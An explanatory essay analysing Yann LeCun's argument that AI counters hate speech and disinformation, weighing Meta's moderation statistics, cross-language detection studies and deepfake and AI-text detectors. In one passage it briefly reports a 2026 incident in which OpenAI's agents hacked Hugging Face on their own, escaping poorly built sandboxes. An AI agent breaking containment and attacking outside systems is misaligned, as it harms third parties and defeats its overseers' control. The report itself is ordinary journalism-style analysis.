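# Yann LeCun's argument that AI is the countermeasure to disinformation and hate speech

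## What LeCun claims and where he has said it

On 19 September 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Intelligence Committee of the United States Senate that "AI is the countermeasure against AI attacks". The official transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that he was referring to attempts to corrupt elections, child sexual abuse material, dangerous misinformation, and deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that pass for recordings of real people. (Misinformation is false or misleading content; disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive.) LeCun holds that AI protects people from such things more than it causes them. His main evidence is the growth in Meta's automated removal of hate speech, meaning attacks on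 people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. He also uses that record to answer a much wider worry, that powerful AI will mostly help people who want to do harm.

LeCun is one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for it with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he recounts joining Facebook in 2013 to create its AI research lab, running the lab until 2018 and then becoming chief AI scientist. He adds that his work at Meta "does not involve developing products or policies", so he was speaking about moderation as a researcher who did not run it. He made all the 2023 statements below while working for the company whose record he was citing, and he acknowledged the influence in an interview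 published as TIME's *Yann LeCun* in September 2023: "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent." He left the company in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He is now executive chairman of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*.

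### What the AI does

The AI in this argument is mostly a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. Engineers train it on posts that people have labelled, adjusting it so its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The rule comes from outside the model, since each platform writes its own definition of hate speech and some countries write one into law.

The platform also has to choose a detection threshold, the score above which it acts on a post. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 posts in a batch of 10,000 break the rule. With the threshold at 0.95, the system might act on 60 posts, 55 of them real violations. At 0.7, it might act on 200, of which 85 are violations and 115 are innocent. Engineers call an innocent post that the system flags a false positive and a violation that it misses a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false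 negatives but increases false positives, and only a better classifier can reduce both at once. A platform can therefore remove more hate speech either because its model has improved or because it has lowered the threshold, and a count of removals doesn't distinguish the two.

LeCun attributes the improvement to a change in training. Older systems needed many labelled examples in each language, so they worked tolerably in a few languages and badly in the rest. The newer ones, he told TIME, start from large multilingual transformers (the neural network design behind most language models), which have already learned from text in many languages and need far fewer examples in any one dialect. In his opening remarks to the Senate, he described that earlier stage as training a model to fill in the blanks. The model learns an internal representation of meaning and style, which engineers can then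 use for other tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. The model can also predict the next word, which is how a chatbot writes. So the advance that produced fluent machine-written text also improved the filters. LeCun never quite says this, but it is part of why he sees the two sides of the contest as drawing on the same progress.

### The statements in order

LeCun discussed AI and the filtering of fake news in 2016, and in March 2021 he argued on Twitter about Facebook's moderation. He made the argument more fully in 2023, after ChatGPT's success had made the misuse of AI a public issue.

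One of them arose from the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. On 22 June 2023 the series held a sold-out debate at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against it. LeCun commented on moderation in an interview that the host, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded with him before the debate. The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet that Griffiths directs, published the transcript.

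Griffiths asked whether helpful and powerful machines might create an existential risk by empowering people "who want to do horrible things". LeCun called the concern legitimate, and as old as the first proto-human to pick up a bone, but said that people had had countermeasures against bad actors "since day one". If the bad actors have powerful AI, he said, then the good people, being "considerably more numerous and well-funded", will have more powerful AI. His example was social media, where he said the best way to take down violent content, terrorist propaganda and hate speech (he did not mention disinformation) "makes massive use of AI", and "in that case, AI is the solution, it's not the problem".

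According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, LeCun instead used his opening statement to propose "objective-driven" AI, whose built-in goals and safety constraints would control its behaviour. He also argued for open-source systems and compared AI safety to the decades of engineering that made turbojets reliable. The audience had just voted 67% to 33% for the motion.

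LeCun's most direct defence of Facebook's record on hate speech is in the TIME interview. Asked whether he was satisfied with the share of hate speech that Facebook's AI correctly flagged, he said it was "far from perfect" and that every violating post the system let through was a failure. He also admitted that it produced false positives and false negatives. But he said automatic detection had risen from about 25% five years earlier to 95% in 2022, and that this progress was "totally due to AI".

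Elsewhere in the same interview, LeCun took a different approach to disinformation, arguing for tolerating the harm without claiming that AI would counter it. He said that generative models anyone could download had been around for several years, and nobody had seen them used on a massive scale to spread disinformation, carry out cyberattacks or design pathogens. The printing press had also helped people with bad intentions spread misinformation, he said, but its benefits were so overwhelming that society might choose to live with the risk.

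The two strands come together in the Senate. The hearing was about AI and national security, with Mark Warner of Virginia in the chair, and LeCun testified alongside Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. The remark about countermeasures came late in the afternoon. Warner had asked whether the public should simply trust AI companies to test their own models. LeCun replied that this was what regulations were for, and gave driving assistance and medical imaging as examples of products that need them. When Warner pointed out that Congress had done nothing about social media, LeCun turned to the history of social networks. Some of their side effects had gone unpredicted, he said, perhaps through naiveté. But for every attack there was now a countermeasure, and he went through elections, child abuse material, misinformation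 and deepfakes. "All of those countermeasures make massive use of AI today." Then:

- AI in this example is "not actually particularly the problem, it's really the solution";
- the removal of objectionable content, "terrorist propaganda and things of that type", had made enormous progress in five years because of AI;
- and this works "as long as" the good guy with AI is better than the bad guy with AI, though there are "considerably more good people more educated with more resources".

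None of this is in the written testimony. The closest passages are a brief mention of society's ability to build "AI tools to defend against adversarial, nefarious, or other harmful content", which LeCun credits to social values, and an acknowledgement that bad actors will use new technology for phishing and misinformation. The claim quoted from the hearing comes from an impromptu, loosely worded answer that included a joke, which is a reason not to read too much into any single word.

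LeCun discussed the subject again in an interview with WIRED in December 2023. In 2026 he expressed the same confidence about other dangers. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried by that year's rogue AI incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable". The *Daedalus* conversation does not discuss moderation.

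### The argument in steps

None of the 2023 answers quoted above runs through the whole argument in order. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. AI has transformed the removal of hate speech.
2. The same holds for disinformation, election interference and deepfakes.
3. Defenders are more numerous and better resourced than attackers.
4. So AI reduces these harms on balance.
5. So fear of bad actors with AI is a weak ground for alarm, or for restricting open models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

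LeCun states the first premise most fully. He gives figures for it, an explanation in terms of training methods, and some admitted errors.

Premise 2 rests almost entirely on LeCun's Senate answer, where he claims less than the premise requires. He says that countermeasures exist and that they use AI, but his examples of actual progress are objectionable content and terrorist propaganda, which are much closer to hate speech than to a false story about an election. As evidence for the premise, he offers a list of problems and an assurance that people are working on them.

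The third premise, that the decent majority will outspend and outnumber bad actors wherever they compete, is more about people and budgets than technology. The argument depends on it most, because it lets LeCun move from hate speech on Facebook to bad actors in general and, at the Munk Debate, to a question about human extinction. His wording changed over the summer. In June he predicted outright that the good people "will have more powerful AI". In September he made the claim conditional, with an "as long as", and described the advantage as one of numbers, education and resources.

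LeCun gives other reasons for step 5 besides step 4. When Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, asked him at the hearing what exactly he was proposing about open source, LeCun answered that the law should neither mandate it nor regulate it "out of existence", and that openness was the way to make the basic technology safe. He also expected AI assistants to become the repository of all human knowledge, and thought that too dangerous for any one company to own. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He conceded to Manyika that one could raise the bar for publishing research on safety or geopolitical grounds, but said that doing so slows down whoever does it. Someone could find these reasons persuasive while rejecting everything he says about moderation.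 It is also possible that moderation works as well as he believes but open models turn out to be dangerous for reasons unrelated to social media.

### A modest reading and a strong one

"AI is the countermeasure against AI attacks" can mean two things. The modest reading is that platforms can't defend against these attacks without AI. Locks are a countermeasure against burglary in this sense, even though burglary is still common. The strong reading is that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so people end up better protected than if neither side had it.

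Much of what LeCun says supports only the modest reading. His statement that countermeasures "make massive use of AI" describes what platforms rely on, as does his remark to TIME that Meta was exposed in countries with ethnic conflicts because it lacked human moderators for every language. He limits even his claim that AI is the solution and not the problem both times he makes it. In the Munk interview he says it is true "in that case", and in the Senate he presents it as "an example".

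The strong reading rests on LeCun's remark to senators that good people outnumber bad ones and have more resources. He would have little reason to say this unless he thought it decided which side prevails. His "as long as" makes the claim conditional, but he also gives his reason for thinking the condition holds. He therefore seems to be asserting the strong version, with a condition he expects to be met.

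Showing that AI finds hate speech that people would have missed is nearly enough to support the modest version. The strong version requires comparing how much AI helps defenders with how much it helps attackers, and a removal rate alone reflects only the help to defenders. Step 5 also needs the strong version, at least so far as it rests on moderation. Someone who accepted only the modest version could consistently want to restrict open models, reasoning that if AI is indispensable to defenders, it matters a good deal who else gets it and how soon.

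## What Meta's record on hate speech shows

LeCun told TIME in 2023 that Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech had risen from about 25% to 95% in five years. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he put the rate at 20 to 25% in late 2017 and 96% about five years later, according to the transcript of his session, *Debating Technology*. Both times he described the higher figure as the share of hate speech that AI took down automatically. If that were accurate, the figure would be almost enough to establish his first premise, that AI has transformed the removal of hate speech.

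He also gave the same explanation, the arrival of pretrained multilingual transformers. Until 2017, he said at Davos, the technology "just wasn't up to snuff", and having people review whatever users flagged didn't scale. (In TIME's printed interview he credits "supervised learning", almost certainly a slip for self-supervised learning, which uses text that nobody has labelled.)

### What the 95% counts

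LeCun's figures closely match a series that Facebook published in its enforcement reports. According to Facebook's timeline *Hate Speech* (2020), the company removed 1.6 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2017, and its technology detected 23.6% of them before anyone reported them. By the third quarter of 2018 the share was 51.9%. Facebook (2021) reported 80.5% for late 2019 and 97% for the end of 2020. The company calls this the proactive rate, which Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines as a share "of the hate speech we removed".

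Facebook's proactive rate leaves out hateful posts that the platform never found. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 500, 480 of which its systems found before any user complained. Its proactive rate is 96%, yet it has removed only 5% of the hate speech. If the company stopped reading complaints, it would remove only 480 posts, but its proactive rate would rise to 100%.

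Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* contains part of an October 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal Facebook documents. According to the documents, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made the company more dependent on AI and inflated the technology's apparent success in its public statistics.

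In 2017 users found three-quarters of the hate speech Facebook removed, and three years later machines found nearly all of it. Removals also grew, reaching 7.4 million pieces in the first quarter of 2024, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). But neither the share found by machines nor the number of removals shows how much hate speech stayed up.

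### What Facebook's employees thought it was missing

According to the Journal's documents, a senior engineer and research scientist estimated in mid-2019 that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the company's rules. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10 to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. The documents also include a March 2021 estimate by another team, which put the share at 3 to 5%.

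Both estimates count views, a detail that later accounts often dropped. *How Facebook Hides How Terrible It Is With Hate Speech*, by Noah Giansiracusa in Wired, reports that Facebook removes 3 to 5% of hate speech, and researchers still cite the figure as a share of content. The share of views can differ a lot from the share of posts. A system that caught only the most popular hateful posts could account for a large share of views while removing only a small share of posts. Counting views may also understate the effect of quick removal, since a post deleted within a minute has hardly any views to count. The estimates also cover only deletion by automated systems, so they leave out posts that people removed after a complaint and posts that Facebook left up but showed to fewer users. Even so, the engineer wrote that Facebook did not have, and possibly never would have, a model that "captures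 even a majority of integrity harms". That is hard to reconcile with a removal rate of 95%, even allowing for two or three years of progress.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, published the company's reply, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He gave no alternative estimate of the share removed. He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", two years before LeCun relied on that rate in TIME. He argued that the better measure was prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content. For hate speech, prevalence was about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) shows the first part of that fall, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Rosen credited AI with a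 significant portion of the decline. When the systems' confidence was too low to delete a post, they could send it to a reviewer or reduce its distribution.

Prevalence is closer to what users care about, because it counts the hate speech they see. The auditor EY also judged Meta's figures for late 2021, including prevalence, to be fairly stated, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). But prevalence can be low at almost any removal rate, because hate speech is a tiny part of what people look at even before any is removed. If deletion had prevented only one in twenty views of hate speech, it would have lowered prevalence from about 0.053% to 0.05%. Platformer's *Facebook's hate speech blind spot* also warned that an average can hide a great deal. Five views in 10,000 could mean that everyone sees a little hate speech or that the members of one minority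 see a lot of it.

The halving is more informative than the level. It is probably the best evidence in Meta's record for LeCun's premise, though he didn't cite it to TIME or at Davos. It supports a somewhat different claim from his, that AI reduced how much hate speech people saw. Quietly showing posts to fewer people may have contributed more to that reduction than deleting them.

### Innocent posts

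Rosen wrote that lowering the threshold so the systems deleted more would harm the people Facebook was trying to protect, such as those describing their experiences of hate speech or condemning it.

Because hate speech is rare, even a good classifier can flag more innocent posts than hateful ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are hateful. A classifier with 80% recall catches 800 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 innocent posts. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 800 out of 1,799, or about 44%. If hateful posts were ten times as common, the same classifier would have a precision of 89%.

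At Davos, LeCun conceded the point for Meta. He said the 96% "probably went too far" because the systems probably took down a lot of good content. He thought a platform should lower its detection threshold in countries "where people just want to kill each other" and around tense elections, and otherwise raise it so that people can argue about controversial questions. This policy seems sensible, but it weakens his earlier claim to TIME that the progress was "totally due to AI". If Meta got some of its extra removals by lowering thresholds, those removals came with more mistakes and were not the result of better models.

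### After January 2025

Earlier that month Meta had announced that it would use automated detection mainly for illegal content and the most serious violations, and rely more on user reports for lesser ones. It ended its US fact-checking program in the same announcement. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes". According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, not counting its action against large-scale spam, and one to two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong. Meta raised its thresholds, required a second layer of review in some cases and switched off the systems that made the most mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that Meta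 also rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people.

Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, less than half the 7.4 million that EMARKETER gave for a year earlier and, according to Engadget, the lowest figure since 2018. Meta said that its mistakes in the United States fell by half over the same period, and by more than 75% by the time of its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today objected that a company which removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. But removing less need not improve precision, the share of removals that were correct, which Meta has since begun to publish. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and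 92% for the end of June 2026. These figures are a modest improvement on the 80 to 90% implied for December 2024, but they cover all of Meta's rules, not just those on hate speech.

Surprisingly, Meta has reported small rises in the prevalence of bullying and violent images at various points since the change, but none for hateful conduct. The before and after figures aren't quite comparable, because posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, however hostile they are. Measured prevalence also depends on the people who label the samples. In late 2025 Meta attributed rises in other categories largely to changes in how it trained its reviewers, and in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) it announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence too. Taken at face value, the figures are awkward for LeCun, since they would mean that Meta could cut its removals of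 hate speech by more than half without users seeing any more of it. Perhaps the posts it stopped removing were mostly innocent or had few viewers, or perhaps the systems that reduce distribution compensated for the fewer removals.

Outside researchers have reported sharper changes. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an analysis of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress in the six months before the change and the six months after. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Social Media Today's *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (2026). Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", in a statement quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

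Both sides could be right, because comments under politicians' posts are a tiny share of what people view on Facebook. The Center's researchers classified the comments with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Even an accurate model can produce many false positives when the categories are this rare. A new president also took office the month Meta changed its rules, so some of the rise may have had little to do with moderation. Still, a fourfold increase is large, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, found much more antisemitic and extremist content on Instagram after the change. Meta disputes that its policies were the cause, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

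### Languages other than English

If LeCun's explanation is right, the newer models should have helped most in languages with little training data. Their absence mattered most in Myanmar. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* draws on whistleblowers' disclosures to examine Facebook's role in the genocide of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. LeCun gave his own account on Twitter in March 2021 (reproduced in The Next Web, 2021). He wrote that when Myanmar's government spread hateful disinformation about the Rohingya, Facebook took down the government's fake accounts and hired moderators who spoke Burmese. They could not keep up with the volume, so the company built a Burmese–English translation system and then detectors for hateful and violent speech in Burmese, "but data was scarce". He said it had developed multilingual systems that needed little data only in the previous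 two years, and admitted that it had not acted fast enough "to prevent some bad things from happening in the meantime".

That supports his claim about the technology and also shows how late the technology came. According to Facebook's timeline, the company announced in 2018, after the worst of the violence, that it had begun using AI to find hate speech in English and Portuguese.

The most thorough outside comparison of moderation across languages is a study of Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all those posted publicly on one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's own rules. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% include tweets that users deleted themselves, so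 Twitter removed a smaller share than that. Scams, by contrast, were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested how well AI could have detected the hate speech. They ran the most popular open classifiers in eight languages, along with Google's Perspective API and GPT-5.1, and gave GPT-5.1 no examples to learn from. No classifier achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate speech but also flagged a great many innocent tweets. The models performed particularly poorly in non-European languages, and they did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English had more training data. Many errors involved swearing and insults that didn't target anyone's race or religion. Others involved tweets that quoted hate speech without endorsing it.

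Later models may do better, and a platform can use context that the researchers didn't have, such as an account's history. But accuracy is probably limited, because people disagree about what counts as hate speech. The native speakers agreed only moderately on whether a tweet was hateful, merely offensive or neutral, with a score of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The same classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% by score, so human reviewers who started from the top would find hate speech quickly. In a simulation of this approach, as many moderators as Twitter reported having would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech. English, French and German speakers got meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Arabic needed at least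 ten times as many moderators as German for a comparable result. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, since enough reviewers to prevent 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

Meta is moving the other way, towards fewer reviewers and more capable AI. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) describes new systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. In one of its examples of early success, a system caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But the examples concern scams, sexual content and impersonation, where the line between allowed and banned posts is usually clearer than it is for hate speech. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré,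 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts it shouldn't have. It also reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It is also unclear how much human judgment remains when the systems make mistakes. Meta promised in March that people would make the final decision when users appeal against losing an account, but by July the only way to appeal was often through more AI, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

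### The AI that ranks the feed

All of these figures concern the AI that finds hate speech. Facebook also uses AI to decide which posts each person sees, and in March 2021 the journalist Karen Hao argued in MIT Technology Review that this had made the problem worse. She argued that Facebook's algorithms had given the company an "insatiable habit for lies and hate speech" because its leaders put growth first and repeatedly weakened or halted efforts to clean up misinformation when those efforts would have slowed growth. If she is right, the moderation systems were partly removing posts that the ranking systems had helped spread, and the removal figures leave out AI's part in spreading them.

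LeCun tweeted about Myanmar during the argument that followed. The Next Web reported that he accused Hao of "factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He said polarization had fallen in many countries where people use Facebook just as much as Americans do, and he blamed cable news and talk radio for polarization in the United States. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led AI work at Facebook, had already told Hao that people would spread lies and hate speech whether or not the company used AI.

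Quiñonero is surely right about that, but Hao's objection was about how far such posts spread once written. LeCun's comparison between countries is a better reply, at least to the charge that Facebook drives polarization. It has less bearing on hate speech, which can spread widely in a country that isn't becoming more polarized. Some evidence from Twitter also supports Hao's mechanism. Tonneau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ranking tweets by engagement amplifies divisive content. They estimate that a typical user reading tweets in chronological order would see a hateful one about every two days, and they expect hateful tweets to appear more often in a ranked feed.

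Prevalence partly accounts for this, because a post that the ranking system promotes gets more views. But it combines the effects of ranking and moderation in one number. To find out whether AI has reduced hate speech on Facebook overall, researchers would have to compare today's Facebook with a version without AI ranking or AI moderation, perhaps one with a chronological feed and human moderators who respond to complaints. Neither LeCun's figures nor Rosen's come from such a comparison.

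## Whether the case carries over to disinformation and AI-made content

LeCun's second premise is that the success he sees with hate speech carries over to disinformation, election interference and deepfakes. His own remarks at Davos give a reason to doubt this. Just before describing the progress on hate speech, he called disinformation a "much more difficult problem to deal with", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

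The wording of a post that calls an ethnic group vermin is usually enough to show that it is abusive. But if a post says that a town's polling stations close at six, a system can't tell from the wording whether that is true. It would need the election office's timetable, because the same sentence could be true in one town and false in the next. Whether the post is disinformation also depends on intent, and someone who misread the timetable may write the same words as someone trying to keep people from voting. The multilingual models that LeCun credits for the progress on hate speech help a system identify what a post claims, but not whether the claim is true.

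### Four different tasks

LeCun's list of countermeasures runs together at least four tasks, and AI is much better at some of them than at others.

Judging whether a claim is true is the hardest part of detecting disinformation. In *The role of AI in the misinformation ecosystem*, Claros and Dalkir (2023) argued that software could recognise likely misinformation, but that comparing a statement with expert consensus still required human interpretation. Language models that search the web can now do much of the reading for that comparison, but they have little to check a claim against when a story is breaking and nobody has established the facts.

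Matching copies of something already judged false is far easier. Software reduces an image to a numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known fakes, so a resized copy still matches. For text, it compares representations of meaning, which lets it find rewordings and translations. A person still has to make the original judgment, but that judgment can then cover thousands of posts. LeCun's experience with hate speech probably carries over best here, though a rewording may change the detail that made the original claim false.

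Platforms can also look for coordinated accounts, such as those registered together that post the same links within seconds of each other. AI can search for these patterns across far more accounts than people could examine, without deciding whether any post is true. This task also comes closest to detecting intent, but genuine campaigners coordinate too, so an analyst may still have to work out who is behind the accounts.

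Finally, a system can try to detect whether AI made a piece of content, but that doesn't establish whether the content is false. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) concerns AI-written text in ordinary journalism, much of which may be accurate. Even a perfect detector would flag those accurate articles, and it would miss a real photograph with a false caption, which can mislead people without any use of AI.

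### Detecting AI-made text

Detectors have become very good at recognising long passages of AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Some of the researchers work for Pangram or Google DeepMind, but the research group Epoch AI got similar results in June 2026 with three commercial detectors. No detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages of about 500 words that models had written from a simple request. Two of the three wrongly flagged none of 495 human-written passages, and the other flagged 19.

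Detectors do worse in conditions closer to a determined influence campaign. In a harder version of Epoch AI's test, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of the AI passages. Shorter passages also give detectors less to analyse, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words, while a social media post may have twenty. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detection on tweets. A detector caught everything that ordinary models wrote from a topic alone, even at a 1% false positive rate, but it caught much less of the output of models that the researchers had trained further.

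Accuracy also depends heavily on the detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI-generated, while Pangram's error rates were near zero. Even good commercial detectors can disagree, as Pangram and GPTZero did on 118 of the 1,000 articles in the newspaper study. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human.

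### Detecting AI-made images, audio and video

Many deepfake detectors score almost perfectly on the datasets researchers build to test them. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected material that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, on social media and on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

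Chandra and colleagues compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Open-source detectors' AUC was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on their original test data.

| Material | Best open detector, original test data | Same detector, circulating material | Best commercial detector, circulating material |
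|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The best commercial detectors labelled 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images correctly. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would label at least 90% correctly. The audio figure may be too high, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. But users tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than typical posts.

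Performance fell partly because the detectors were out of date or poorly tuned. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open models on some of the new material, the best reached 75% accuracy on video and 86% on audio. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) chose better training settings for a simple open model, which then reached 81% on the images, almost matching the best commercial tool.

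Political material shows the same gap between images and video. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and real items alleged to be deepfakes. No academic or government detector had an AUC above 0.75. On images, GPT-5 scored 0.97 and four commercial tools scored at least 0.94, which is good enough to be useful to a fact-checker. On video, GPT-5 scored 0.85 and the best commercial tool 0.78. Most of the videos were fake, and labeling every video fake would have been right more often than any of the three commercial video tools.

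Newer detectors perform better. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a product of their company, BitMind, which keeps retraining on new fakes that outside participants compete to supply. It scored 0.92 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images and 0.82 on the videos, slightly better than the best commercial tools in the original test. But with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of real videos, it caught just 24% of the fakes. If a platform ran it on 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, it would catch 24 fakes and flag 99 real videos, so only about one flag in five would be right. These errors are much easier to manage for a journalist checking a single suspicious clip than for a platform scanning everything its users upload.

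Video generators have improved too. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to produce 16,056 fake counterparts. Seven established detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on public reference data, but averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on the new clips, which is about chance. People recognised only 53% of the clips from closed commercial generators as AI-made. Detectors based on specially trained multimodal models caught an average of 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the team simulated what happens to videos as people share them online.

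The team made these clips for the test, so the results don't show how often such videos circulate or fool people. But they are strong evidence against LeCun's assurance to senators that a countermeasure to deepfakes existed, at least if he meant one that recognises realistic fake video from its content alone.

### Watermarks and provenance

A platform can learn a file's origin without inferring it from the content if the tool that made the file leaves a mark. A watermark is a signal, often invisible, that a generator puts into its output. A provenance record is information attached to a file about how it was made and edited. The best-known standard for such records is Content Credentials, from a coalition called C2PA.

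At the 2023 hearing, Senator Angus King of Maine asked LeCun whether platforms could label AI-generated images this way. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript, LeCun said it was technically feasible for images, video and audio, but that the industry would have to adopt a common standard and people would have to use products that followed it. He saw no easy method for text. He said that attempts to hide a signal in the frequency of different words were "very far from perfect", and that the person who posts a text should be responsible for it.

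His condition that products comply is harder to meet with the open models he defends. A company that runs its own generator can watermark everything it produces, but it has much less control over a model that other people download and modify. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma pointed out moments later that the United States couldn't tell the Emiratis, who had released their own open model, what to watermark.

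Adoption has been patchy even among companies that support the standard. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all joined C2PA, but when The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube indicated to viewers that it wasn't real, and only in the video's description. Lin and colleagues warn that partial labelling could make matters worse, because users may assume that unmarked items are trustworthy. Provenance records are probably more useful for showing that a photograph is genuine, since an honest photographer has good reason to keep them.

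### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

LeCun didn't offer AI as the remedy for disinformation when he was asked about moderation at Davos. He said that Meta's fact-checking programme, which the company was ending in the United States, "doesn't scale", because a few organisations with small staffs could check only a small part of what circulated. He expected crowdsourced notes, written by users, to have much better coverage. He also said Meta had never thought it had the legitimacy to decide what was right or wrong for society.

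Meta took the idea from Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, and began with X's published algorithm. A volunteer proposes a short note with sources under a misleading post, and other volunteers rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. That requirement makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but it also slows them and leaves most unpublished.

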